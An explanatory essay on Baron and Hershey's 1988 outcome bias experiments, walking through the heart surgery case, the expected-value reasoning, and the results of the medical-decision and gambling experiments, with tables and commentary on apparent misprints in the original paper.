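# Baron and Hershey's 1988 outcome bias experiments and the difference between a good decision and a good outcome

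## Why a good decision can have a bad outcome

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its outcome even when the outcome gives no further information about how good the decision was. The psychologist Jonathan Baron and the decision scientist John Hershey looked for it in five experiments at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), they reported that people rate the same decision as worse when it turns out badly, even when they know everything the decision maker knew. Calling this a bias also requires an argument that a good decision can end badly.

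One of Baron and Hershey's cases concerns a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. Chest pain has forced him to stop work he enjoyed, and it interferes with travel and recreation. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The case has two versions, identical except that the operation succeeds in one and the man dies in the other. On average, subjects rated the physician's decision higher in the version where the operation succeeds.

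Decision quality is how good a choice was given what the decision maker knew and valued at the time. Outcome quality is how good the result was, including the effect of luck. The man's death is a terrible outcome, but the quality of the decision to operate depends on the 8% risk of death, the five years the surgery could add to his life and the pain it could relieve, all of which the physician knew about beforehand.

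### The numbers before and after the operation

Start with years of life. Without surgery the man can expect ten more. With surgery he has a 92% chance of surviving the operation and then living about fifteen more years, and an 8% chance of living none:

0.92 × 15 + 0.08 × 0 = 13.8 years

So surgery gives the patient 3.8 more years on average, even without counting the relief from pain. Based on years alone, it would remain the better choice until the risk of death reached one in three. Both figures assume that 70 is the average age a survivor reaches. If that age already allows for deaths during surgery, the comparison is 15 years against 10, and the case for operating is stronger.

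Years are a crude measure, though. A man might care much more about being alive next month than about living to 70 rather than 65, and he might mind the pain a great deal or hardly at all. Expected utility accounts for these preferences. It is the sum of each possible outcome's value to the person multiplied by its probability. In their second experiment, Baron and Hershey asked subjects to rate how desirable ten more years with pain would be, on a scale where a successful operation is 100 and death from surgery is 0. On that scale the operation is worth 0.92 × 100 + 0.08 × 0 = 92, so operating is right if the ten years with pain rate below 92 and wrong if they rate above it.

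Someone who counted only years would value the ten years at about 67 (ten fifteenths of 100), well under the threshold. Someone who strongly dreads dying soon might value them at 95, which would make refusing surgery the better choice for that person. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about this operation. Baron and Hershey chose the 8% figure because pilot data suggested that subjects would find the choice difficult.

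Now suppose the patient dies. The 13.8 years came from the risk and the life expectancy with surgery, and the ten years compared with it came from the life expectancy without surgery. The 92 came from the risk and the ends of the scale. His death changes none of these inputs, so surgery was still the right choice.

If a hundred such men all have the operation, about 92 survive and about eight die. The group lives a further 1,380 years in total, compared with 1,000 if none of them have it. A critic who marks down the eight decisions that ended in death is rating the same choice differently, and can't tell the physician how to choose better, because nobody could have identified those eight men in advance. Baron and Hershey argue that an outcome cannot by itself improve the decision that led to it unless the decision maker is clairvoyant.

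By the same reasoning, a bad decision can have a good outcome. If the risk of death were 50%, the patient could expect to live 7.5 more years with surgery, less than the ten he could expect without it. If length of life is all he cares about, he should refuse. Half the men who accepted would still survive and feel that they had chosen well.

### An old distinction

Decision analysts, who help people choose by setting out the options, probabilities and values, take this for granted. Baron and Hershey quote Ward Edwards, who wrote in 1984 that "a decision is therefore a bet" and that people must judge it by the stakes and the odds. Edwards called this "a very familiar elementary point".

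Antoine Arnauld complained in the Port-Royal logic of 1662 that people "fail to discriminate between fortune and wisdom". He added that they are ingenious at finding a character defect to explain another person's misfortune. Arnauld offered this psychological claim as an observation. Baron and Hershey wanted to find out how well people who are not decision analysts recognize the distinction between a good decision and a good outcome.

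### When an outcome is evidence

A simple demonstration that people take outcomes into account would not settle this, because it often makes sense to do so. To separate the sensible cases from the mistaken ones, Baron and Hershey sort information about the possible outcomes and their probabilities by who has it. Actor information is what only the decision maker knew when choosing. Judge information is what only the judge knows, the judge being whoever evaluates the decision afterwards. Joint information is what both of them knew. (The judge and the decision maker can be the same person at different times, as when someone looks back on a choice of their own.)

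In an ordinary hospital, a physician has plenty of actor information, which is information that people judging the decision later don't have. The physician has examined the patient and may have noticed that he was frail or unusually fit. A colleague who hears about the case a month later lacks those impressions but knows that the man died, and the death is a clue to what the physician knew.

As a made-up example, suppose the colleague thinks it equally likely that the physician faced a 4% or a 20% risk of death. If the patient dies, the colleague should put the chance that the physician took the 20% risk at about 83%, because a death is five times as probable under that risk. If the patient survives, that chance falls only from 50% to about 45%. When failures are rare, we can learn much more about a decision from a failure than from a success. Baron and Hershey mention that we do not usually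 set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well, and this difference gives some justification for that habit. They accept that someone who knows only the outcome can reasonably start from the hypothesis that a disaster, such as a space-shuttle accident, came from a badly made decision.

An outcome can also inform later decisions of the same kind. In Baron and Hershey's example, a person who has no idea how many cards in a deck are red learns something by drawing one. If every proportion seemed equally likely beforehand, a single red card raises the estimated chance of red on the next draw from one half to about two thirds (assuming the first card goes back into the deck). A person who knows the deck is ordinary and returns each card after drawing it learns nothing. The lesson also applies only to later draws and does not make the first choice of deck any wiser. Similarly,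 the death of the first patient to undergo a new operation should make a hospital more cautious about the second, while one more death from a procedure with a well-established risk of 8% should change very little.

When the decision maker knows a lot that the judge does not, results may be the best evidence the judge can get, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead the judge about what they knew. Baron and Hershey note, in the version of the paper on Baron's website, that Vlek (1984) called judging by outcomes the "frequentistic" way of thinking about decisions under uncertainty.

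Because outcomes have these legitimate uses, Baron and Hershey did not think earlier research had established a bias. Zakay (1984) had found that managers use good outcomes as one criterion for evaluating other managers' decisions. But managers rarely know everything their colleagues knew, so this practice may be sound. Walster (1966) had found that subjects judged a driver more "responsible" for an accident when the damage was worse. But responsibility can mean how much punishment someone deserves, and there are decent reasons to punish more heavily when the harm is greater. It is usually hard to find out what a person knew, severe harm is some sign of negligence, and a consistent rule sets a clearer precedent.

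So the experimenters have to remove the actor information. In the heart case, the subject reads the risk, the life expectancies and the description of the man's pain, all of which is joint information. The outcome is the only thing the subject knows that the physician did not. Once the colleague weighing a 4% risk against a 20% risk knows that the figure was 8%, the death provides no further evidence about the risk the physician faced. Baron and Hershey also avoided the trouble with "responsibility" by asking subjects to evaluate the quality of the thinking that went into the decision.

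The story does not specify how much the man values ten years in pain, so subjects have to judge that for themselves. One subject may think the operation clearly correct and another may think it a mistake without either showing bias. But a death on the operating table is no evidence about what the man or his physician valued beforehand. A subject should therefore assume the same value in both versions of the story and give both the same rating.

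### Two routes from outcome to evaluation

Even without the actor information, an outcome might distort an evaluation in two ways. Baron and Hershey diagram these as two routes from "outcome information" to "evaluation of decision". One route is direct, and the other passes through "judged probability of outcome". On the second route, the judge first revises how likely the outcome seemed, then uses that revised probability to evaluate the decision.

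The second route involves hindsight bias, which is judging an outcome to have been more probable beforehand because one knows that it happened. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving subjects scenarios and asking them for the probabilities of various outcomes. Some of the subjects learned which outcome had occurred and then estimated the probabilities that people without this knowledge would give. Their estimates for that outcome were higher than those that uninformed subjects actually gave. Actor information cannot explain the difference, because the people whose judgments they were estimating had read the same scenario and knew nothing extra.

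Hindsight bias could lead a judge who hears that the heart patient died to feel that the operation was always very dangerous, with perhaps a 40% risk of death. At that risk, surgery offers an expected 0.6 × 15 = 9 years of life, less than the ten years without it, so the judge concludes that the physician chose badly. The judge's reasoning is sound, but it starts from a mistaken estimate of the risk.

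Baron and Hershey thought hindsight bias probably leads to unfair evaluations of this sort, though nobody had yet shown it. They wanted to know whether an outcome changes the evaluation even when the judged probability stays the same, so the story gives the 8% figure. If the judge accepts that figure, the outcome can't affect the rating by changing the judged probability, and any difference between the ratings of the two versions must be a direct effect of the outcome.

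An earlier study of nurses shows the problem with leaving the probability out of the story. Mitchell and Kalb (1981) had nurses read about lapses by other nurses, such as leaving a bed railing down. In some versions the patient fell out of bed, and in others no harm followed. Knowing the outcome affected how probable the nurses thought it had been and how responsible they held the nurse in the story. The shift in judged probability could have been hindsight bias. It could also have been a fair inference, since a fall suggests that the patient was restless or confused, which a nurse on the ward might have known. Mitchell and Kalb argued that judged probability did not explain judged responsibility, because the two were not significantly correlated across subjects with the outcome held constant. Stating the probability in the story is a more direct solution than using a correlation afterwards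 to work out whether the outcome affected judged responsibility through judged probability or independently of it.

Telling subjects that the risk was 8% does not guarantee that they believe it. A subject who reads that the patient died may decide that this patient must have been in worse shape than average. Baron and Hershey concede that this might have happened in their experiments, but they argue that the resulting judgment would still be biased as long as the subject had no good reason to doubt the information. That seems right, but some of the effect would then have come from subjects changing their estimate of the risk. The experiments are therefore better evidence that outcome bias exists than that outcomes always affect ratings of decisions directly.

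### Luck and rationality in Baron's textbook

In his textbook *Thinking and Deciding*, Baron uses "rational" to describe the kind of thinking that people would want to do to achieve their goals.

By this definition, good thinking is thinking that achieves goals. People have to choose a way of thinking before they know how things will turn out, so they would want the one with the best prospects. For a man whose values favor the operation, that is the thinking that leads to surgery, whether he ends up among the 92 or the eight. The definition is easy to misread as judging thinking by its result, so that the physician whose patient lived seems to have thought well and the physician whose patient died seems to have thought badly. *Thinking and Deciding: a chapter by chapter review*, a reader's guide to the fourth edition written for the forum LessWrong, summarizes Baron's view as "rationality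 is what wins", which someone could take to mean that the winners must have been rational.

The fifth edition of Baron's book covers this topic in its own section, "Rationality and luck" (3.1.3, page 70). The section is in the chapter on rationality, between "The meaning of rationality" and "Objections to rationality". The fourth edition (2008) has a section with the same title in the same position. The fifth edition's index lists outcome bias on page 71, along with Hershey, and on page 49, in the chapter on how researchers study thinking. Hindsight bias is covered later, in section 6.2.4, among the errors people make in judging probability. This separation fits the 1988 diagram, because hindsight bias is a mistake about a probability, whereas outcome bias can occur even when the judge has the probability right.

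Baron organizes the book around three kinds of model, and he explains why he wants to keep them separate in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making* (Baron, 2012). Normative models are standards for evaluating judgments and decisions. Descriptive models are psychological theories of how people actually make them. Prescriptive models are designs for improving them. In these terms, a bias is a systematic departure from a normative model, as opposed to random error.

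For outcome bias, the normative part is the argument from the heart case: if the judge has all the relevant information, the rating should be the same whether the man lives or dies. Baron holds that such standards need a justification, usually philosophical or mathematical, that doesn't depend on what people are observed to do. If researchers took ordinary people's ratings as the standard, a rating that dropped after a death would be correct by definition, and there would be no bias to find. For the same reason, the experiments cannot prove the standard. Answering a critic who thinks outcomes should count takes arguments, because more data showing that people do count them would not support either position.

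The standard is also fairly undemanding. Baron points out that the right answer to a decision problem usually depends on the decision maker's values, so researchers more often check whether a person's responses are coherent with each other than whether each one is correct. In the heart case, we can see that the physician got two different ratings for the same decision without establishing that surgery was the right choice.

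Baron and Hershey's main suggestion is that people depart from the standard because they overextend a useful rule. Bad outcomes often come from bad decisions, so people learn to judge decisions by their results, and they keep doing so even when they already have all the relevant facts.

Judging decisions by their results breaks the normative standard in some cases, but that doesn't mean everyone should drop the rule. A manager who can't find out what her subordinates knew, and who suspects them of shading their accounts, might do well to keep judging them by results. Baron and Hershey say that applying the rule too widely is ordinarily fairly harmless, but they worry about cases where the verdict has serious consequences, such as malpractice suits and elections. For decisions that turned out badly, they suggest reconsidering the choice from the decision maker's viewpoint at the time. They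 later disagreed with the psychologist Raanan Lipshitz about how far the legitimate uses of outcomes extend.

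## The surgery and medical test experiments

In Baron and Hershey's surgery experiments, every subject in Experiments 1, 2 and 4 rated both the success and the failure version of each case. Psychologists call this a within-subjects design. Popular accounts of outcome bias often describe a between-subjects design, in which each person sees only one version, with one group reading about a patient who lives and the other about a patient who dies.

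People differ a lot in how they feel about risky surgery. The within-subjects design keeps those differences from affecting the result by comparing each subject's two ratings with each other, so a small sample can detect a small effect. But a subject who remembers giving the successful operation a 1 may write 1 again for the failed one, which makes the bias look smaller than it would among people who saw only one version. Baron and Hershey mention both the advantage and the drawback.

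### Fifteen decisions and twenty students

For Experiment 1, Baron and Hershey recruited 20 undergraduates with a sign on a campus walkway and paid them by the hour. Each student rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 to -3. A 3 meant that the decision was clearly correct and the opposite would be inexcusable, a 1 meant that it was correct but the opposite would also be reasonable, and a 0 meant that the two were equally good. The negative ratings mirrored the positive ones, with -3 meaning "incorrect and inexcusable".

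Fourteen of the fifteen cases formed seven pairs that differed only in the outcome. Baron and Hershey placed the two cases in each pair far apart in the questionnaire. Half the students read about the failed heart operation first and the successful one ninth, and the other half read all the cases in reverse order.

| Decision | Success | Failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery, physician decides | 0.85 | -0.05 | 0.90 |
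| Heart surgery, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Liver surgery, physician decides | 0.45 | -0.30 | 0.75 |
| Liver surgery, patient decides | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Worthless test for a foot infection | 1.15 | 1.20 | -0.05 |
| Choice between two tests, result indicates disease A | -0.07 | -1.30 | 1.23 |
| Choice between two tests, result indicates disease B | -0.22 | -1.35 | 1.13 |

On average, students rated a decision 0.70 points higher when it turned out well. If outcomes made no difference, a gap that large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments. In the heart case, the physician's average rating fell from roughly "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too" to roughly "equally good" when the patient died. Even then, students on average did not rate the decision as incorrect.

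The average also doesn't show how often the outcome made no difference. Twenty students each rated seven pairs of cases, for 140 comparisons. They rated both cases the same in 65 comparisons (46.4%), the success higher in 62 (44.3%), and the failure higher in 13 (9.3%). Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

These are shares of pairs, not of people. *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making* (Liaw, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) describes the result as almost half of participants preferring the decision with the good outcome, but Baron and Hershey don't report how many of the 20 did so overall. Liaw and colleagues did count people in their own study, in which 181 doctors and medical students rated good and bad outcomes of simple bets. On balance, 86 favored the good outcomes, 86 favored neither and 9 favored the bad ones.

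### The pairs about tests

The one pair with no outcome effect concerned a physician who ordered a test for a foot infection. The test was so inaccurate that prescribing an antibiotic was the best course whatever the result. The test came back negative and the physician prescribed the antibiotic anyway, which cured the patient in one version and failed in the other. Subjects rated the decision to order the test 1.15 after a cure and 1.20 after a failure. A plausible reason is that the physician ignored the test result, so the antibiotic's success or failure had nothing to do with the decision to order the test, but one pair and 20 subjects are too few to establish that.

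The largest effects came from the choice between two tests, where the result did determine the treatment. A patient was equally likely to have disease A or disease B. Surgery always cured A, while the treatment for B worked a third of the time. Test 1 correctly identified 92% of patients with A and 80% of patients with B. For Test 2 the figures were 86% and 98%. If the wrong treatment never works, the chances of a cure are:

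Test 1: 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.80 × 1/3 = 59.3%

Test 2: 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.98 × 1/3 = 59.3%

The tests are equally good, so this is a rare case in which the scale has a right answer, 0. The physician always chose Test 1. The average ratings were close to correct when the patient recovered, at -0.07 and -0.22, but dropped to -1.30 and -1.35 when treatment failed.

Subjects had some excuse for lowering their ratings after a failure when the test indicated A. Surgery always cures A, so a failed operation proved that the test had been wrong about this patient, although the physician could not have known that when choosing the test. Subjects had much less excuse when the test indicated B. Treatment for B fails two times in three even when the diagnosis is correct, and after a B result from Test 1 the chance of failure was about 70%. Failure was therefore expected and gave very little information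 about the test, yet the ratings fell by almost as much.

### Physicians and patients

Students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the story said, despite the instructions, or they might have held physicians more responsible for bad results. To check, Baron and Hershey looked separately at the heart and liver cases in which the patient made the choice. In 17 of these 40 pairs, students rated the decision higher when it succeeded, and in 4 they rated it higher when it failed. The effect was statistically significant, at 0.48 points, but smaller than the 0.80 points for physicians' decisions. The difference between the two effects was borderline significant (p = .05). Beliefs about physicians could therefore explain part of the bias, but probably not all of it.

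Most of the effect for patients came from the liver case, however. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) calculated effect sizes for the original heart cases using d, the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation. They found a d of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.99) when the physician decided and 0.21 (-0.23 to 0.66) when the patient decided. So the heart case, the one people usually retell, provides only weak evidence on its own, and the patient version is compatible with no effect.

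The seven pairs together give a d of 0.90, with an interval from 0.37 to 1.42. This is nearly twice the d for the heart case, partly because Aiyer and colleagues derived it from the significance test, which divides by the spread of the subjects' differences instead of the spread of their ratings. It is good evidence that the effect exists in this set of cases, but it doesn't show that the shift was nearly twice as large as in the heart case.

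### What subjects said about outcomes

After the experiment, Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Those seven still showed a statistically significant bias, including in the cases where the patient decided.

Two of the eight, including the unsure one, volunteered that they thought they had taken the outcome into account even though they should not have. Four said they had not taken it into account, but their average biases were 0.43, 0.29, 1.43 and 0.71, with a mean about the same as the whole group's. The outcome evidently influenced their judgments even though they thought they had ignored it.

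Eight people is a small group, but their answers help show how subjects understood the question. In everyday speech, "a bad decision" sometimes means a decision that ended badly. A subject who took the question that way would rate the failures lower without misjudging the decision itself. Someone who says the outcome should not count presumably did not take the question that way.

### A finer scale and a useless X-ray

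Baron and Hershey ran Experiment 2 with 41 new students, after dropping three others who seemed to have misunderstood the task. The scale now ran from -30 to 30, to encourage finer distinctions. The students rated the eight heart and liver cases again, along with four new cases about a cancer test. They also rated the importance of arguments for and against each decision, and Baron and Hershey used these ratings to test one explanation of the bias.

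The bias appeared again in the surgery cases, where a good outcome raised the rating by 4.97 points when the physician decided and by 4.15 when the patient decided. In the heart surgery case, the physician's decision was rated 19.9 after a success and 15.7 after a failure, and the patient's was rated 18.5 and 15.4. Across all 12 cases, students rated the decision with the better outcome higher in 49.1% of 244 pairs, lower in 16.0% and the same in 34.8%. There were fewer ties than in Experiment 1, as expected with a finer scale, but also more pairs in which the failure got the higher rating. Some of these extra differences are probably noise that the coarser scale had hidden.

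In the new cases, a woman has a 5% chance of having a cancer that is curable, but treatment causes more pain the longer it is delayed. She and her physician have agreed not to treat it immediately unless the probability is at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers, but it would also give a false alarm in 20% of women without cancer. The probability of cancer after a positive result is the share of positive results that come from women who have it:

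True positives: 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04

False positives: 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19

Probability of cancer after a positive result: 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19) = 0.04 / 0.23 = 17.4%

The probability after a positive result is below the 20% threshold, and after a negative result it is only about 1.3%. The agreed policy is therefore to wait whatever the X-ray shows. Since the X-ray in the story has a cost and some danger, the physician should not order it.

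The margin is narrow, since a positive result would have pushed the probability of cancer just over 20% if the initial chance had been 6% instead of 5%. A student who did not do the arithmetic could easily have thought the test worthwhile, especially since the story said the physician would have treated the woman after a positive result.

In two of the four cases, the physician orders the X-ray, gets a negative result and does not treat. In the other two, the physician neither tests nor treats. Each pair includes one case in which the woman turns out to have cancer, which is then harder to treat, and one in which she does not.

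| Physician's choice | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the X-ray | 16.8 | 11.2 |
| Does not order the X-ray | -1.0 | -9.3 |

Subjects rated testing above not testing, whatever the outcome. The physician who ordered a useless X-ray and whose patient had cancer got a rating of 11.2, while the physician who rightly skipped it and whose patient was healthy got -1.0. On average, ordering the X-ray raised ratings by about 19 points and a good outcome raised them by about 7. The students gave much more weight to what the physician did than to the outcome, but they were wrong about which choice was better. Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988), in *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning*, had similarly found that many subjects would order a costly scan that could not change the treatment.

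Baron and Hershey report an effect of outcomes of 3.50 in the cancer cases, but their table implies 6.95, the average of a 5.6-point gap with the X-ray and an 8.3-point gap without it. The version on Baron's website also gives 3.50, so this is not a typing error in one copy. The reported figure is almost exactly half of what the table implies, so they may have divided the total by the four cases instead of the two pairs. That mistake would not affect the significance test, but correcting it would make the effect in the cancer cases the largest in the experiment instead of the smallest.

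### Removing surgical skill as an excuse

In a pilot study for Experiment 4, some subjects gave surgical skill as a reason for taking the outcome into account when predicting how competent the physician would be. This is reasonable if the physician who recommends the operation also performs it, because a failed operation might be a sign of poor surgical skill.

The instructions for Experiment 4 separated deciding on a procedure from performing it. The physician made the decision for a patient who was unable to decide and would accept the physician's advice. Staff at a large hospital performed the procedure, and the physician had no control over which staff member did it. The quoted risks were those of that hospital. The subjects had all the relevant information the physician had, and no more could be obtained.

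Twenty-nine students rated 12 cases on the same scale from -30 to 30. Eight cases were the same as in Experiment 2, but four in which the physician faced an uncertain risk replaced the four in which the patient decided. In the heart case, for example, one study at the hospital found a 12% risk of death and another found 4%, which still averages 8%, and there was no reason to trust one study more than the other. The uncertainty did not significantly change the size of the bias.

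The students also predicted the physician's future competence as a decision maker, on a scale from 0 (the least competent physician in the United States) to 100 (the most competent). They were asked to imagine that patients would use these predictions to choose a physician, which makes it harder to mistake the question for one about how well this case turned out.

At the end, Baron and Hershey asked subjects whether the outcome should count in rating the decision and in predicting competence, as two separate questions. They used a person's ratings only if the person answered no to the corresponding question. The 29 subjects exclude four people who answered yes to both. Another four answered yes or were unsure on the competence question, which left 25 sets of competence ratings.

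A good outcome still raised the decision ratings by 2.90 points and the competence ratings by 3.41. Both results were statistically significant, though not by a wide margin. Subjects who showed a large bias on one measure tended to show one on the other, with a correlation of .85. Many of those who said the outcome should not influence them also said they thought it had. Most of these admitted to being biased and said they had not thought much about the role of outcomes until they saw the questions at the end.

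The competence result depends heavily on one pair. In the heart case with the uncertain risk, predicted competence was 77.8 after a success and 66.2 after a death, a gap of 11.6 points. The gaps in the other five pairs average less than 2 points, and in one of them the mean was slightly higher after the failure. More subjects favored the success than the failure in every pair, but the average gap of 3.41 points probably overstates how much a typical failure lowered predicted competence.

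The results for the decision ratings also contain a probable misprint. According to the paper, students rated the decision with the better outcome higher in 31.0% of 174 pairs, lower in 12.6% and equal in 43.7%, which adds up to only 87.3%. The first two figures correspond to 54 and 22 pairs, which together make 76 pairs, or 43.7%, so the figure labeled "equal" is almost certainly the share of *unequal* pairs. The share of ties should then be 56.3%. The competence figures of 26.7% higher, 11.3% lower and 62.0% equal do add up to 100%.

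The exclusions make it harder to dismiss the bias as a disagreement about what the question meant, but they depend on most people rejecting outcomes as a criterion, as most of the Pennsylvania students did. When Aiyer and colleagues gave the heart case to separate groups online, only 44 of 705 participants said that the outcome probably or definitely should not count. The Pennsylvania students answered after rating the same decisions with both outcomes, which may have made the inconsistency obvious to them. The two groups also differed in other ways that could explain why their answers differed.

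### Comparing effects across the scales

Dividing each effect by the range of its scale puts the three experiments in common units.

| Experiment and rating | Effect | Range of scale | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, all pairs | 0.70 | 6 | 11.7% |
| 2, surgery, physician decides | 4.97 | 60 | 8.3% |
| 2, surgery, patient decides | 4.15 | 60 | 6.9% |
| 2, cancer test, as printed | 3.50 | 60 | 5.8% |
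| 2, cancer test, from the case means | 6.95 | 60 | 11.6% |
| 4, decision quality | 2.90 | 60 | 4.8% |
| 4, predicted competence | 3.41 | 100 | 3.4% |

These shifts are modest. They appear to shrink from one experiment to the next, but the experiments used different scales, and the same percentage of two scales need not represent the same change of opinion. The competence scale ranks a physician against every other physician in the country, while a single point on the scale in Experiment 1 separates a correct decision from a toss-up. The experiments also used different mixtures of cases, and the largest effects in Experiment 1 came from a choice of tests that the later experiments left out.

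Experiments 2 and 4 allow a closer comparison, because they share a scale and four pairs of cases: heart surgery and liver surgery with a known risk, and the cancer cases with and without the X-ray. Across those pairs, the average effect was about 6.0 points in Experiment 2 and 2.8 in Experiment 4. The new instructions, which ruled out surgical skill, could have contributed to the drop, but so could other differences. Experiment 4 also excluded people who thought outcomes relevant, asked for a second rating of each physician, and used a different small group of students.

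## The gambling experiments and the search for an explanation

Baron and Hershey thought subjects might find the medical cases implausibly simple, since real medical decisions are rarely so clear-cut. A subject who read that an operation carried an 8% risk of death could also suspect that the physician knew something more, such as that the patient looked frail. For Experiment 3, they switched to gambles for money. They told 40 students to assume that a fair roulette wheel determined every chance event and that the person choosing had no relevant information beyond what the story gave.

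### A sure $200 or a spin of the wheel

In one story, a 25-year-old man with a steady job gets a letter inviting him to visit Quiet Pond Cottages, where he has been thinking of buying property. As a prize for visiting, he can choose either $200 or an 80% chance of $300. He must mail in his choice before the visit, and he will learn the result of the gamble even if he doesn't take it.

The gamble is worth 0.80 × $300 = $240 on average, $40 more than the sure $200, but it isn't right for everyone. If $300 has a desirability of 100 and nothing has a desirability of 0, the gamble has an expected desirability of 80, so a man who rates $200 above 80 should take the $200. The result of the spin doesn't affect whether gambling was a good decision. Yet on the scale from 30 to -30, students rated the decision to gamble 7.5 on average when the man won and -6.5 when he lost.

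The experiment used four choices like this one, each with four endings, and every student rated all 16 cases.

| Choice | Took the riskier option and won | Took the riskier option and lost | Took the safer option; the riskier one would have lost | Took the safer option; the riskier one would have won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 for sure, or 80% chance of $300 | 7.5 | -6.5 | 15.1 | 9.3 |
| 25% chance of $200, or 20% chance of $300 | 12.6 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
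| $100 for sure, or 50% chance of $200 | 3.0 | -8.9 | 18.1 | 12.4 |
| $20 for sure, or 10% chance of $200 | 2.1 | -4.2 | 14.6 | 8.7 |

Winning raised the rating of the riskier choice by 9.91 points on average. Students rated the winner's decision higher in 60.0% of 160 pairs and the loser's higher in 11.9%. The effect equals 16.5% of the scale, compared with 11.7% in Experiment 1. The bias did not shrink, as it should have if suspicions about hidden medical knowledge had produced the earlier results. The stories differ in too many other ways to conclude much from the increase. The figures also come from only 40 people, and when Aiyer and colleagues replicated the 1988 work, they repeated Experiment 1 but not the gambles.

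The first two choices in the table differ only in that the second divides both chances of winning by four. For someone who maximizes expected utility, this can't change which option is better. If a sure $200 beats an 80% chance of $300, then a 25% chance of $200 beats a 20% chance of $300. But some students favored the riskier option in only one of the two choices. Most of them favored it when neither option was certain (9 out of 10 in the cases where the man gambled and won, and 18 out of 21 in the cases where he gambled and lost). Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had reported this pattern in people's own choices in 1979, and called the special appeal of a sure thing the certainty effect. The students apparently judged the man partly by what they would have preferred themselves, and then adjusted that judgment according to the outcome.

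### Outcomes of the option not taken

Nobody finds out how a patient who died in surgery would have done without it, but with a gamble the experimenter can tell subjects the foregone outcome, which is what the option not chosen would have yielded. Students rated the man's decision to take the sure $200 at 15.1 when told the gamble would have lost, and at 9.3 when told it would have won. Across the four choices, the average difference was 5.03 points, about half the effect of actual outcomes. In 46.5% of 159 pairs, students gave the higher rating to the man who had missed nothing, and in 13.2% they gave it to the man who had missed a bigger prize.

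The man goes home with $200 in both versions, so the students cannot just have been rating how well off he ended up. They must have compared what he got with what he could have had.

Baron and Hershey took the idea for this test from regret theory. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, proposed that people who discover that another option would have been better may feel regret in addition to any financial loss, and may accept less money on average to avoid that regret. Loomes and Sugden published a similar theory in the same year. On this account, an investor who expects to be upset if a stock rises when he doesn't own it has an extra reason to buy it.

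Regret theory doesn't justify the students' ratings, because it concerns regret that people anticipate when they choose. If the man takes the $200, he has an 80% chance of learning that he missed another $100. If he gambles, he has a 20% chance of learning that he gave up $200. He knows both of these chances before he mails his answer. A student who thinks regret matters could reasonably rate the choice of the $200 higher or lower because of it, but should give the same rating whether the gamble would have won or lost.

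### The ordinary deck and the mystery deck

In the first four experiments, subjects rated cases that were identical except for the outcome, and most of them noticed this. The design might have suggested to them that the outcome was supposed to matter. Experiment 5 removed this cue by showing each subject only one outcome. Another objection was that subjects had little except the outcome to go on, so Experiment 5 also included a good reason to prefer the decisions of the person who lost.

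The 111 subjects were students in a class Baron taught on thinking and decision making. Each imagined taking part in an experiment with another student from the class, who would twice choose between two gambles for both of them. The subject could then either let the other student make two more choices or take over.

Baron and Hershey used eight yes-or-no questions to measure subjects' willingness to let the other student choose. They asked whether the subject would let the student decide if the experimenter paid the subject an extra $5, $3, $2, $1 or nothing for doing so, and if the subject had to pay the experimenter $1, $3 or $5. The score was the number of yes answers. Subjects answered once before they knew anything about the student's choices and again afterwards.

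In between, they read about two decks of cards. A red card would win $20 for each student, and a black card would win nothing. The ordinary deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, which both students had checked. The mystery deck had an unknown mixture, and neither student could inspect it. The other student picked a deck for the first draw, switched decks for the second, and either won both times or lost both times.

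| Order and result | More willing | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery deck first, wins | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery deck first, loses | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary deck first, wins | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary deck first, loses | 2 | 8 | 16 |

Sixty-seven of the 111 subjects did not change their answers. Of the 44 who did, 38 moved in the direction of the outcome. The difference between winning and losing was statistically significant for each order of the decks.

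When the mystery deck came first, the subjects who changed were mostly trusting the wrong person. Suppose every proportion of red cards, p, seems equally likely at the start. The chance of red on the first draw is then one half for either deck. The card goes back into the deck after the draw, but its color is a clue to p:

Chance of red after a red card: average of p² / average of p = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

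Chance of red after a black card: average of p(1 − p) / average of (1 − p) = (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3

The chance of drawing red from the ordinary deck stays at one half. The student who drew a red card from the mystery deck and then switched traded a 2/3 chance of $20 for a 1/2 chance, losing $3.33 on average. The student who drew a black card and switched traded a 1/3 chance for a 1/2 chance, gaining $3.33 on average. So the loser made the better second choice, and the winner drew a second red card only by luck.

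The exact numbers depend on treating all proportions as equally likely, but the ranking is the same under any starting belief that favors neither color, unless the person is certain that the mystery deck is exactly half red. Someone who suspects the experimenter of filling the deck with black cards might think that switching was right in both cases, but even then the winner chose no better than the loser.

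A few subjects noticed that the student could learn from the mystery deck. Many others, especially those who read about a loss, criticized the student for choosing it. But with two draws and every proportion of red cards equally likely, the mystery deck is the better one to start with. The losing student followed the plan of staying with it after a red card and switching to the ordinary deck after a black one. This plan yields an expected 1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 13/12 red cards, worth about $21.67, compared with $20 for two draws from the ordinary deck.

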